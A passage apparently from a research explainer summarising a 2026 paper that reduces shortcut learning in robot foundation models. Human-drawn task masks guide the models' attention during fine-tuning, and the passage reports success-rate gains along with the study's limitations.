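Robots pose a different problem, because nobody can list every object that might appear on a table. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what is relevant instead. People mark the robot and the objects relevant to a task in recorded videos, and a small network learns to predict such masks from an image and an instruction.

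When the team fine-tunes a robot model on a new task, an extra loss compares the model's attention to each part of the image, $\bar a$, with the mask, $w$, after scaling both to sum to one:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\bar a}{\sum_i \bar a_i} - \frac{w}{\sum_i w_i} \right\rVert_2^2.$$

The gradient of this loss often conflicted with that of the main objective, which was to imitate the demonstrated movements. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 steps in one run, and in such steps the team removed the conflicting part of this loss's gradient. The robot doesn't use the mask network after training.

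On eight simulated tasks, the average success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 83% to 88% in familiar scenes and from 41% to 71% in scenes with irrelevant objects scattered on the table. Three other robot models also improved. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 80 of 150 trials with unfamiliar distractions, up from 40 with ordinary fine-tuning.

The overlap between the model's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93, but this is weak evidence because the extra loss trains the model to match such masks. The success rates are stronger evidence. The main results compare the method only with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether adding random objects to the training scenes would have worked as well. A mask also cannot remove a cue on the relevant object itself, such as the colour of a mug that always stood in the same place.
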